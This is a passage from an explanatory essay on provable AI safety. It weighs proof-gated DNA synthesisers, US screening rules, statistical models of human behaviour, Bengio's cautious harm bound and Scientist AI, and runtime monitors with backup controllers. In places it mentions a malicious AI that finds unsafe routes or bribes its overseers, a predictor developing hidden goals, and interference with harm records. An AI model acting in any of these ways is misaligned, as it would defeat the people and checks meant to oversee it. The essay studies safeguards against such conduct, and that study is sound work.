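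Engineers can aim to prove the first step, given some assumptions about the hardware. The second step is a claim about living things, and biologists can only offer evidence for it. If the biologists are wrong about a sequence, the machine will still make it as designed, and the engineers' theorem will still be true.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the axioms. They reason that if a system has no proof of safety, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a malicious AI might find it. This reasoning is fair for a digital device with a complete description. For a living body, however, a missing proof may mean only that the axioms leave too much out, and plenty of harmless DNA could not be proved harmless. The argument therefore supports proofs about the synthesiser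 much better than proofs about what it makes.

### What the gate depends on

A benchtop synthesiser sits in a laboratory where its owner can open the case. Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys, so it can no longer approve anything. They acknowledge that an attacker might trigger this mechanism just to disable machines. They list two related open problems: proving that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack, and proving that a sensor's readings are genuine. HACMS doesn't help much here, because it excluded attackers with physical access to the vehicle.

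Someone also has to maintain the rule. Tegmark and Omohundro do not want small groups of people to control dangerous equipment directly, since an AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail them. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro adds that people think too slowly to supervise a very capable system, and wants humans to "define the loop" instead of being in it. A biosafety board whose signature opens the gate is also a small group, though its members would have time to think, and outsiders could inspect their decisions before any machine acted on them. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a second layer of contracts that control changes to the first, for example by requiring a vote. The hardware could check that enough members had voted for a sequence, but not whether they understood it.

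A gate also works best where doing nothing is safe. If a DNA synthesiser rejects an order, the usual result is a delay, but an insulin pump can't safely withhold every dose. A gate on the pump would need a rule for which doses suit the patient at that moment, and that rule would need a model of the patient's body. For the same reason, a gate can't replace a model of people in a system that has to keep running, such as a car that can't always stop in traffic.

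### "Provably safe for humans"

Supporters and critics have argued about DNA synthesis in more detail than any other case. A synthesiser turns a text file of genetic letters into DNA molecules. Researchers can order DNA from a company or make it on a benchtop machine, and they use it to develop drugs and study genes. Somebody could also use it to make a dangerous pathogen, and AI may make it easier to design one.

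Tegmark and Omohundro considered a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. They wanted gates at every stage. Chip factories would sell only processors with provable safety checks, and drones and DNA synthesisers would not operate without a proof. They also wrote that AI for biochemical design would synthesise only what was "provably safe for humans".

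Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposals, objected that nobody can prove this. He argued that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of two billion atoms, of an especially simple kind. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

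Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, made a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that the proposal asked for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that biologists have not even identified all the genetic material in the human body, and that a proof would also need quantum chemistry.

Omohundro replied that the proposal was much narrower. A body such as a biosafety board, not an automatic system, would decide which sequences are safe, and the proof would show only that the machine makes no others. Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms already need a committee's approval for risky work, and Omohundro wanted at least that much control over machines that anyone can buy for a few thousand dollars.

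The critics had read the 2023 text correctly, though. A proof that a design is safe for humans is a proof about humans, and no permitted list can provide one. Omohundro's reply is better understood as a change to the proposal. It is a good change, because the objection about simulating bodies does not apply when the board can use any evidence it likes, including a long record of harmless use.

Ammann gave a different reply that keeps some biology in the proof. Predicting exactly how many times an infected person will cough would indeed take an impossible amount of measurement and computing. Ruling out infection might take much less, because the model would only need to cover how a virus enters a cell.

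### Three rules for the same machine

These replies lead to two different rules for a synthesiser, and Dalrymple and colleagues had already sketched a third in 2024.

Omohundro's permitted list leaves the least to prove. It also blocks dangerous sequences that biologists have overlooked, which a list of prohibited sequences would let through.

A permitted list also blocks nearly everything new. A gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ from it by one letter and about 4.5 million that differ by two. A researcher looking for a better enzyme may want to test thousands of these, and no board could study them one at a time. The board could approve a whole class at once, such as every variant of a particular harmless gene, but it would then be making a claim about millions of sequences that nobody has examined.

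Under Ammann's rule, a board would not have to decide on each new sequence. The AI would pair every protein that a virus's genes code for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model how each pair interacts in a tiny patch of cell membrane. The gate would reject the sequence unless the AI could prove that none of these interactions gets the virus into a cell. With, say, ten viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, the AI would have to model 30,000 pairs, which is a large task but far smaller than simulating a body.

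Ammann accepts that this would rule out some useful gene therapies, many of which use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. It could also block vaccines that teach the immune system to recognise the protein a virus uses to enter cells.

Ammann suggests a further stage that would let more useful work through. Researchers would build up a store of antibodies against each potentially dangerous protein, and synthesisers would refuse only those proteins that have no antibody. Hospitals would make the antibodies when needed, and a monitoring network would look for threats in the environment. Ammann calls this too hard for current technology. It would also bring people back into the safety argument, because protection would depend on someone noticing an outbreak and on patients receiving treatment in time.

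The third rule has the widest scope. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example, an AI "bioengineering agent" checks whether the risk of harmful applications of a sequence stays below a conservative limit. The specification covers pathogens, toxic chemicals and anything else that could damage human health. The world model has to describe how molecular structures relate to disease, a kind of model that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds think is out of reach. It would also have to represent people, because someone has to carry out a harmful application.

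The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help to make a pathogen and accept those that could improve health, but the same viral gene might do either. It is also difficult to choose a limit on the probability of harm. If the limit is one in a million for each sequence, ten million approved sequences could include about ten harmful ones within that limit. A lower limit would block more of the research whose risks biologists understand poorly, and there is a lot of it.

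| Rule | What the proof would cover | What is left to biological judgement | Useful work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted list (Omohundro) | The machine makes only sequences that the board has signed | Whether each signed sequence is harmless | Anything new, until the board approves it |
| No help with entering human cells (Ammann) | In the model, no protein from the sequence gets a virus into a cell | Whether the model includes every way in, and whether other harms matter | Some gene therapies, vaccines and drugs |
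| Limit on the risk of harmful use (Dalrymple and colleagues) | In the model, the risk stays below the limit | How molecules cause disease, what people might do with them, and where to set the limit | Anything with a high or very uncertain risk |

### Is a virus harmless if it cannot enter a cell?

The principle behind Ammann's rule is sound, because a virus can copy itself only inside a cell, and one that cannot enter any human cell therefore cannot infect a human. The rule is also cautious, since many viruses that do enter human cells cause little or no illness.

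The proposed check is narrower than the principle. It tests proteins in pairs, but some viruses enter cells with several proteins acting together, and many first attach to sugars on the cell's surface. Surface proteins also differ between tissues and between people. A model that omits any of this may miss a real way into the cell, in which case it is not a sound over-approximation. Viruses also mutate, so a proof about the sequence a customer ordered doesn't cover its descendants.

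At best, Ammann's rule would support the claim that a sequence cannot produce a virus that infects humans. That guarantee would be valuable, but it would not cover other kinds of biological harm. A toxin can injure someone without any virus, many bacteria cause disease without entering cells, and a virus that attacks crops or livestock could do great damage without infecting a person. Dickson also mentions the use of gene editing to insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA. A gate that relied on Ammann's rule would still need other rules for toxins, bacteria and agriculture.

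### Screening and AI-designed proteins

Synthesis companies compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. When software flags a match, they look into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. This is closer to a prohibited list than a permitted list, which no company uses, and it lets most research go ahead. Events since 2025 have shown how well this kind of rule works for new designs.

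Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, summarise a study that many of them published in *Science* in October 2025. They had found that AI design tools could make proteins of concern hard for screening software to recognise, and that the altered proteins might still have worked. The software's developers then released updates that detected more of them. A laboratory follow-up, with harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggested that the design tools tested were probably not good enough to make a protein that both worked and escaped the updated software.

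The 2026 study gave four updated programs a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved on the originals. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that updated software is effective against widely used design tools, but warn that it would fail if AI learned to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Programs that predict what a sequence does might then be necessary, but none is ready for use.

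A formal proof would not have prevented the original problem. If engineers had proved that a synthesiser refused every order the software flagged, the theorem would have been true both before and after the update. The mistake was the biological assumption that unflagged sequences are harmless. A list of permitted sequences would have avoided this, since a newly designed protein would not be on it, but it would also have blocked thousands of harmless designs.

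The biological step can also go out of date quickly. *ADAPT* (2026) reports that in April 2025 the US National Academy of Sciences judged AI tools incapable of designing a virus from scratch. In September, researchers published the first working genomes generated entirely by AI, for viruses that infect bacteria. The Academy's judgement was not exactly wrong, because these genomes were still close to natural ones and existing software can detect them. But anyone who had used the judgement to set a long-term limit on risk would have needed to reconsider that limit within five months.

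*Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) sets out a plan for screening by function. It argues that this is feasible, despite the vast number of possible sequences, because working proteins have to satisfy physical and chemical constraints that software can learn. The plan starts with toxins, the easiest case, and leaves the more complicated ways in which pathogens cause disease until later. A gate's rules might develop in the same order, starting with well-understood harms and reaching the general risk limit of Dalrymple and colleagues only much later.

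### The gate in the 2026 rules

In the United States, screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised a virus. In the following years, private developers produced screening software for synthesis companies, and an industry group agreed common standards in 2009. According to *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a page from ASPR in the US health department, federal guidance recommended but did not require that makers of benchtop machines identify dangerous sequences before synthesis. Writing as the head of a synthetic-DNA business, Gammack said in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible companies accept the cost of screening while others can win orders by skipping it.

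The White House issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers and screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

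The requirement for benchtop machines is very close to Tegmark and Omohundro's gate. The one large difference is that the policy does not ask for a mathematical proof that a machine cannot run without authorisation. NIST will verify screeners by testing them, including with simulated attacks, so the gate will be measured and not proved, in the terms used for the insulin pump. A proof about the machine could strengthen the gate, particularly against someone who tampers with the controls, but biologists and testers would still have to judge the quality of the screening.

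The technology for such a gate partly exists. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) describes a free, automated screening service that works with benchtop machines and keeps customers' orders private. The service could keep the most dangerous pathogens out of most people's reach for many years, though advances in protein design are likely to weaken it gradually.

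Even the targets for the industry fall well short of a guarantee. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of providers will screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent will identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Those would be large improvements, but a provider that does not screen would still have no gate.

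The new policy has similar gaps. It does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, together with leading DNA manufacturers, called for screening legislation in an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the duty beyond federally funded research, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them. One of them, a Senate bill from January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

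National rules also reach only part of the market. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34 per cent. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers.

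The American policy will take full effect in October 2027, if NIST has the money and staff to do its part. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new rules, quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, who is concerned that the rules apply only to new synthesisers. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in laboratories, and a proof about a new synthesiser would not affect those older machines.

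## The view that uncertain parts should be learned from data, bounded statistically and monitored

A gate allows a proof to leave people out only if the machine behind the gate can wait. A car in traffic often can't, so its designers need some account of what other drivers will do. One group of researchers would learn this from data. They would observe people, fit a statistical model, work out how wrong the model could be, and include that margin of error in the proof. Since the margin could also be wrong, they would keep checking the model while the system runs.

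Two of the main supporters of this view are Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal. Both co-authored the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, and their methods can be combined with behaviour sets. They differ from supporters of behaviour sets mainly in expecting the limits to come more from measurements than from cautious guesses.

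### Learning the model and checking its assumptions

A conventional verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. If the system is software with a clear interface, engineers can let the modelled environment do anything the interface allows. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) doubt that this will work for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and a model that allows everything will produce many spurious bug reports about crashes that real traffic would not cause.

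They would learn the model instead, for instance from the behavior of people in driving simulators. A learned model can also be wrong. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what people want from what they do, and its accuracy depends on how much data there is and which features of the situation the designer included. Seshia and colleagues therefore want the model that the verifier checks to include the uncertainty in every learned number.

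They also want the designer to find assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for safety and that the system can check as it runs. Ideally these would be the weakest sufficient assumptions, but they must also be quick to check and, where there is an operator, easy to explain. For example, a car cannot observe whether the driver behind intends to stop, but it can check that the vehicle behind is 20 metres away and not gaining. This condition will often be violated when there is no real danger.

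### A driver as a set of probabilities

*Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2014) is an early example of this approach. Volunteers drove four simulated courses while a camera tracked their arms and a phone app prompted them to answer calls or texts. The researchers sorted the recordings into 150 clusters by the road ahead and the driver's posture. Within each cluster, they counted how often the car kept its lane, changed lanes or drifted off the road in the next 1.2 seconds.

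They turned these counts into a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Their chain had a set of possible values for each chance, where an ordinary one has a single number, and the verifier looked for the values that made an accident most likely. For example, if a driver has a probability between 0.01 and 0.03 of drifting off the road on each of three stretches (invented figures), the worst-case chance of drifting off at least once is 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7 per cent. A single estimate of 0.02 would give 5.9 per cent.

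In the experiment, distraction raised the calculated probability of leaving the road for every driver, though by different amounts. Ignoring uncertainty made the results look much safer, while giving each probability its own interval made them very pessimistic. A third method kept only the combinations of probabilities that explained the observed counts reasonably well, and its results fell in between.

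The "confidence level" in this work needs care. For an observed probability p₀ and a confidence level CL, the interval is:

CL × p₀ to (2 − CL) × p₀

At a stated confidence of 95 per cent, the method of Sadigh and colleagues turns an observed frequency of 0.20 into an interval of 0.19 to 0.21, however many observations there were. A conventional 95 per cent confidence interval from 100 observations would run from about 0.12 to 0.28, and narrowing it to 0.19 to 0.21 would take more than 6,000 observations. Their intervals also shrink as the stated confidence rises, whereas conventional ones widen. Their confidence level expresses how far the modeller trusts the data, and a safety certificate would need the conventional kind. The model also assumed that each driver stayed either attentive or distracted for the whole manoeuvre, which the researchers planned to change.

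### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, puts a margin of error around any prediction without assuming that the model behind it is right. The engineer collects n cases that played no part in training, records the model's error in each, and chooses an acceptable miss rate α. Then:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

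q = the k-th smallest of the n errors

P(the next error is at most q) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and engineers measure its error for 19 pedestrians. For a miss rate of 10 per cent, they use the 18th smallest error, because 20 × 0.9 is 18. If that error is 0.6 metres, the robot assumes the next pedestrian will be within 0.6 metres of the predicted spot. When all 20 errors are put in order, the new pedestrian's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so it has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being among the smallest 18. The guarantee holds even if the model predicts poorly, but the circle around the predicted spot will be larger.

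The step "equally likely to take any of the 20 places" depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. Exchangeability holds if all 20 pedestrians come at random from the same population, but not if the first 19 were office workers at noon and the next is a child leaving school.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over everyone. If one pedestrian in nine is a child, a margin that covers 95 per cent of adults and only 50 per cent of children still covers 90 per cent of pedestrians. An assume-guarantee contract that must hold in every circumstance needs a separate margin for children, and enough data on children to calculate it.

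The guarantee also covers only one prediction at a time. Engineers can extend it to a whole walk by recording the largest error in each walk and applying the formula to those errors. This widens the margin, because the largest error in a walk is bigger than a typical one.

### Predictions that widen when a person surprises the robot

A fixed margin is too wide for people who walk straight to the door and may be too narrow for someone who suddenly turns back. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that adjusts its predictions to the person in front of it. The example is a small quadcopter sharing a room with a walking person.

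The robot's model gives each action u that the person could take a value Q(u), which is higher for actions that lead more directly to the person's supposed goal. The probability of an action is then:

P(u) = exp(β Q(u)) / (the sum of exp(β Q) over all available actions)

Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the model fits the person, whereas economists and psychologists usually treat it as a measure of how rational the person is. The model predicts that the person will take the direct route when β is high, and assigns every action the same probability when β is zero. The robot stores a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these after every movement it detects, giving less weight to older movements.

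In a simple example, a person can take either a direct step or a sidestep, and the direct step's value is higher by one. If β is 3, the direct step is about 20 times as likely as the sidestep. The robot initially gives β = 3 and β = 0 equal probability. The person then sidesteps to avoid spilt coffee that the robot doesn't know about. That one step lowers the probability that β is 3 from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. The robot now predicts a much wider range of positions and plans a path further from the person.

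The robot accepts a plan if the predicted chance of a collision is at most 1 per cent. Its own movements have a stronger guarantee, a worst-case limit on how far it can stray from its planned path, even in wind. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a safety guarantee involving a person is only as good as the predictions about that person.

The method has two weak points as a basis for proof. The predictions widen only after the person first does something unexpected, which may be too late if they are already close. Even at β = 0, the model assumes the person picks a new direction at random at every step. At a metre a second, such a person typically ends up about three metres away after nine steps, while somebody walking straight to an unexpected place would be nine metres away. This matters less if the robot replans often enough. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated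 Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) aims to speed up the calculation.

Other researchers want to learn the whole world model this way. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version of it together, so that a verifier can work on the symbolic one. It cites recent methods that measure the error between the two. Such a measurement would be useful, but it does not include the error between the learned model and real people.

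### Asking the most cautious plausible theory

The methods so far start from one model and allow for its errors, but Bengio prefers to keep many models at once. In his February 2024 post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he wrote that confidently wrong predictions of harm are unacceptable from a very capable AI. A single model that fits the data well can make this mistake in a new situation, even when another model that fits equally well would have predicted the harm.

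*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the approach to a committee. Each member has a theory of the world that fits the evidence, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority could outvote that member. But if the committee acts only when its most worried member puts the risk within a set limit, the true risk is also within that limit.

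Real committees contain cranks, so the method weights each theory by its posterior probability, which combines how plausible the theory was beforehand (its prior probability) with how well it has predicted the data. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. The highest risk of harm according to any theory it keeps becomes the bound. (This α has nothing to do with the miss rate in conformal prediction.)

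Take three theories about how a patient responds to a drug, again with invented figures:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Risk of harm from the next dose |
|---|---|---|
| Normal response | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Sensitive | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Severe allergy | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is about 0.8 per cent. If α is 0.05, the guardrail drops the allergy theory and the bound is 2 per cent. If α is 0.005, it keeps all three and the bound is 50 per cent.

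The theorem also requires α to be less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory for the bound to hold at every moment with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If that prior was 0.2 and the doctors want 95 per cent assurance, α must be below 0.01. In the example, they would have to take the allergy seriously and withhold the dose.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that exploded if a payout was too high. There were 1,024 theories of how the arms paid out. The theorem requires an α below about 1 in 20,000 for 95 per cent assurance. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to one, the guardrail allowed many dangerous actions. At intermediate values, it performed much like the simple average.

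This is a statistical form of the old conflict between sound and useful models, and the paper lists over-caution first among its open problems. The list of theories must also include the true one, which is harder to ensure for people than for gambling machines. If it doesn't, more data will favour the theories nearest to the truth, and even the one that predicts the most risk may underestimate it. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the paper, accepts the theorems and asks whether anything can enforce the assumptions independently.

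The calculation would also need a predictor that can weigh theories about the whole world and report the result honestly. Bengio's team has been designing one called Scientist AI. Their summary of the 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, describes a non-agentic system that could be a foundation for safe superintelligence. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scientist AI* that the aim is to make a system more intelligent while limiting its goals and its means of acting.

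Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the formal case. The training data mark the difference between "somebody claimed X" and "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A guardrail then withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimate, would raise the risk of harm too far. The central theorem is:

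P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such errors.

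In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the non-profit behind the work, expects the predictor to monitor other AI systems and block their harmful actions. The paper explains that the safety case covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals, and leaves out honest mistakes. For a proof about a patient or a crowd, honest mistakes are the main concern. The paper also leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

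### How much evidence a small probability needs

Suppose a designer wants to show that part of a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be 0.9999ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at 29,956 trials. About 30,000 trials without a failure therefore support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. If one trial fails, the designer needs about 47,000 trials in total.

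Running 30,000 trials may take an afternoon for software in a simulator, but it would take 82 years for an operator who does one emergency drill a day. The trials also have to be independent. If 30 volunteers do 1,000 trials each, the results describe those 30 people well but operators in general rather poorly.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This inference is uncertain, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37 per cent chance of passing that test. It would take three million miles without a failure to reach 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one per million miles.

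With 9,999 cases, conformal prediction can guarantee a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 only as an average over all the samples the engineers could have drawn. The margin is then the largest error among those cases, and the margin from their particular sample has a 37 per cent chance of missing more often than that rate. Reducing this chance to 5 per cent takes about 30,000 cases, as before.

Small errors also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues apply a discount of (1 − ε)ⁿ for errors in the world model. With an ε of 0.001, this gives a lower bound of only about 0.37 on the chance that the model holds for 1,000 steps, which is 100 seconds for a car that updates its model ten times a second. The steps don't have to be independent, as long as ε limits the risk at each step given that the model has held so far.

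The true figure may be much higher than this lower bound. If a model of pedestrians goes wrong only when somebody new comes into view, most steps carry no risk. But the designer needs evidence that failures are limited in this way. Without it, a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 1 in 100,000, and showing that ε is that small takes about 300,000 independent trials without a failure.

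### People react to the system

All these calculations assume that future conditions will resemble the trials. But people, unlike a processor running a new program, change their behaviour around a new machine. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2021) list human adaptation among the particular challenges of applying formal methods to robots that work with people. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars once they get used to them, and that a safety figure from earlier tests might then no longer hold.

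Suppose people step in front of a warehouse robot in 1 encounter out of 100, and the robot fails to stop in time in 1 of every 200 such cases. The collision rate is then 5 in 100,000 encounters. Now suppose the staff begin stepping in front of the robot in 1 encounter out of 20, because they have learned that it nearly always stops. The rate rises to 25 in 100,000, although the software has not changed. If the limit is 10 in 100,000, the robot met it before the staff changed their behaviour and exceeds it afterwards.

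Conformal prediction's exchangeability assumption fails here because encounters from the first month and the twelfth are no longer interchangeable. An adaptive version by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès (2021) widens the margin after each miss and narrows it after each success, which keeps the long-run miss rate on target whatever people do. This suits a delivery forecast better than a collision warning, because the method widens its margin only after a miss. Fisac and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the person doesn't react to the robot. They consider this realistic for a small drone that stays out of people's way.

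The 2024 harm bound can, in principle, handle adaptation better, because a theory in that framework can describe a whole sequence of events, including how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the system. The bound still holds when people adapt if the list of theories includes the right one about how they do so. However, data from the first year may not help to identify that theory. "Staff will go on as they are" and "staff will start taking risks in the second year" make the same predictions for the first year, so the evidence cannot change their relative probabilities. Whether the second theory affects the guardrail's decisions therefore depends on how plausible someone thought it was at the start.

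Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pair of theories, "harm has occurred" and "harm has been recorded", which fit the data equally well until the recording fails. They suggest treating interference with the records as a harm in itself and keeping both theories in the cautious set.

A forecast can also change what it forecasts, as when a warning about a shortage causes panic buying. The Scientist AI design treats the published answer as an action and predicts what would follow from each possible answer. If several answers would be self-fulfilling, separate, audited code has to choose between them. That makes the choice visible, but the system still needs a good model of how people respond to announcements.

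### Runtime monitors and backup controllers

No amount of earlier data can rule out such changes, so this view depends heavily on a runtime monitor that keeps comparing observations with the world model. In the self-driving car that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch, the backup controller would have fewer safety rules and a world model with fewer assumptions about the surroundings. Its only goal might be to stop without hitting anyone, even if the car never reaches its destination.

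The standard arrangement is the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It lets engineers use a complicated controller that they cannot verify. They prove that a simple backup can keep the system safe from any state in some set R, the recoverable states. The rest is a loop:

1. The system starts in R.
2. Before each short period, the monitor checks that the system will stay safe and still be in R at the end of it, whatever the main controller does.
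3. If the check succeeds, the main controller keeps control for that period.
4. If the check fails, the backup takes over at once, while the system is still in R.

The main controller can then never take the system out of R, so the backup can always recover it. The proof requires no facts about the main controller, which could be a neural network that nobody understands.

Suppose an AI is driving a car at 20 metres per second, with a backup that can brake at 6 metres per second squared and a monitor that checks every tenth of a second. The worst the AI can do between checks is accelerate, say at 3 metres per second squared. The car would then travel about two metres before the backup took over and just over 34 more before it stopped. The AI can therefore keep control as long as the next 36.4 metres are sure to stay clear.

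Whether the car is "sure to stay clear" still depends on predicting how people will move, but only for the three and a half seconds until it has stopped. That is much easier than predicting a whole journey. It's still too long to allow for every possible movement, since a sprinter could cover up to 45 metres in that time. The designer therefore needs a tighter limit from data, with all the difficulties above, but only for a few seconds at a time.

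*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the same idea to AI agents built on generative models. It defines the safe set as the largest region from which some course of action still avoids failure. Outside that region, the agent will eventually fail whatever it does, so a guardrail has to step in before the agent leaves it. The agent generally doesn't know the true state of the world and must rely on its own estimate, so an error in that estimate could put the boundary in the wrong place.

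*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) presents a more theoretical version. Its agent weighs many models of the world and bars its own optimising policy from acting when its expected future value falls below a threshold. The paper proves that this happens rarely, and that it does happen in certain situations full of "unknown unknowns". No program can compute exactly when the value crosses the threshold, so a real monitor would have to approximate it.

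Monitors are much better at checking some assumptions than others. If a proof assumes that nobody moves faster than 13 metres per second, one cyclist going faster shows that the assumption is false. If it assumes that people step in front of the robot in 1 encounter out of 100, no single event contradicts it, and the monitor may need hundreds of encounters to detect a change. Monitors can also raise false alarms. One that checks ten times a second and wrongly raises an alarm once in 10,000 checks will hand control to the backup about every 17 minutes.

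### Does a guarantee make monitoring pointless?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who criticised the proposals for DNA synthesisers, thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but sees a contradiction in it, arguing that anyone who really believed they had a guarantee would not need a monitor.

This would be right if the guarantee were unconditional, but the theorems in this field have the form "if the assumptions hold, the system is safe", and a monitor checks whether the assumptions hold. An engineer can be certain of the theorem and still doubt that pedestrians will behave as it assumes. The remark is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed", which suggests to most people that nothing is left to check, and of any design in which the monitor detects a failed assumption only after the harm is done.

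Once a system relies on a monitor, the monitor's reliability becomes part of the safety case. If the proof is correct, harm can occur only when an assumption fails and the rescue fails too:

P(harm) ≤ P(an assumption fails) × P(the monitor or backup fails, given that it has)

If an assumption about pedestrians fails on 1 journey in 100, the monitor and backup, like the interlock in the chemical plant, have to prevent harm in 99 per cent of those cases to keep harm to 1 in 10,000 journeys.

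This is also the best reason to have a monitor. By the same arithmetic as before, engineers could show a 99 per cent success rate with 299 independent staged failures, if the system handled every one safely. Together with evidence that the assumption fails on no more than 1 journey in 100, this result could replace 30,000 journeys without an accident. This works only if the staged failures resemble the ones that people will cause.

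## The view that guarantees about such systems are out of reach

No theorem can establish that staged failures resemble the ones people will cause. Sceptics see the same problem wherever a safety proof involves a person or a living body. Their argument, which goes back to the Cold War, is that engineers can prove things about models, but these proofs can't guarantee anything about the world.

### The moon over Greenland

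On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) concluded that proving the software correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Designers write a specification in terms of a model of the world, and programmers write the program in terms of the same model. The proof shows that any system that follows the program will meet the specification. Smith calls this "relative consistency", because it shows only that two descriptions agree. Nobody had put the moon in the model, so a program that mistook the moon for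 missiles could still have been proved correct.

A program can be proved to meet its specification and still not do what its user wanted. Suppose a program must take a number C and find A and B such that A × B = C. Someone enters 14, hoping for 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14, which meets the specification. The programmer then adds a rule that neither A nor B may be 1, and the program returns −1 and −14, which meets the revised specification.

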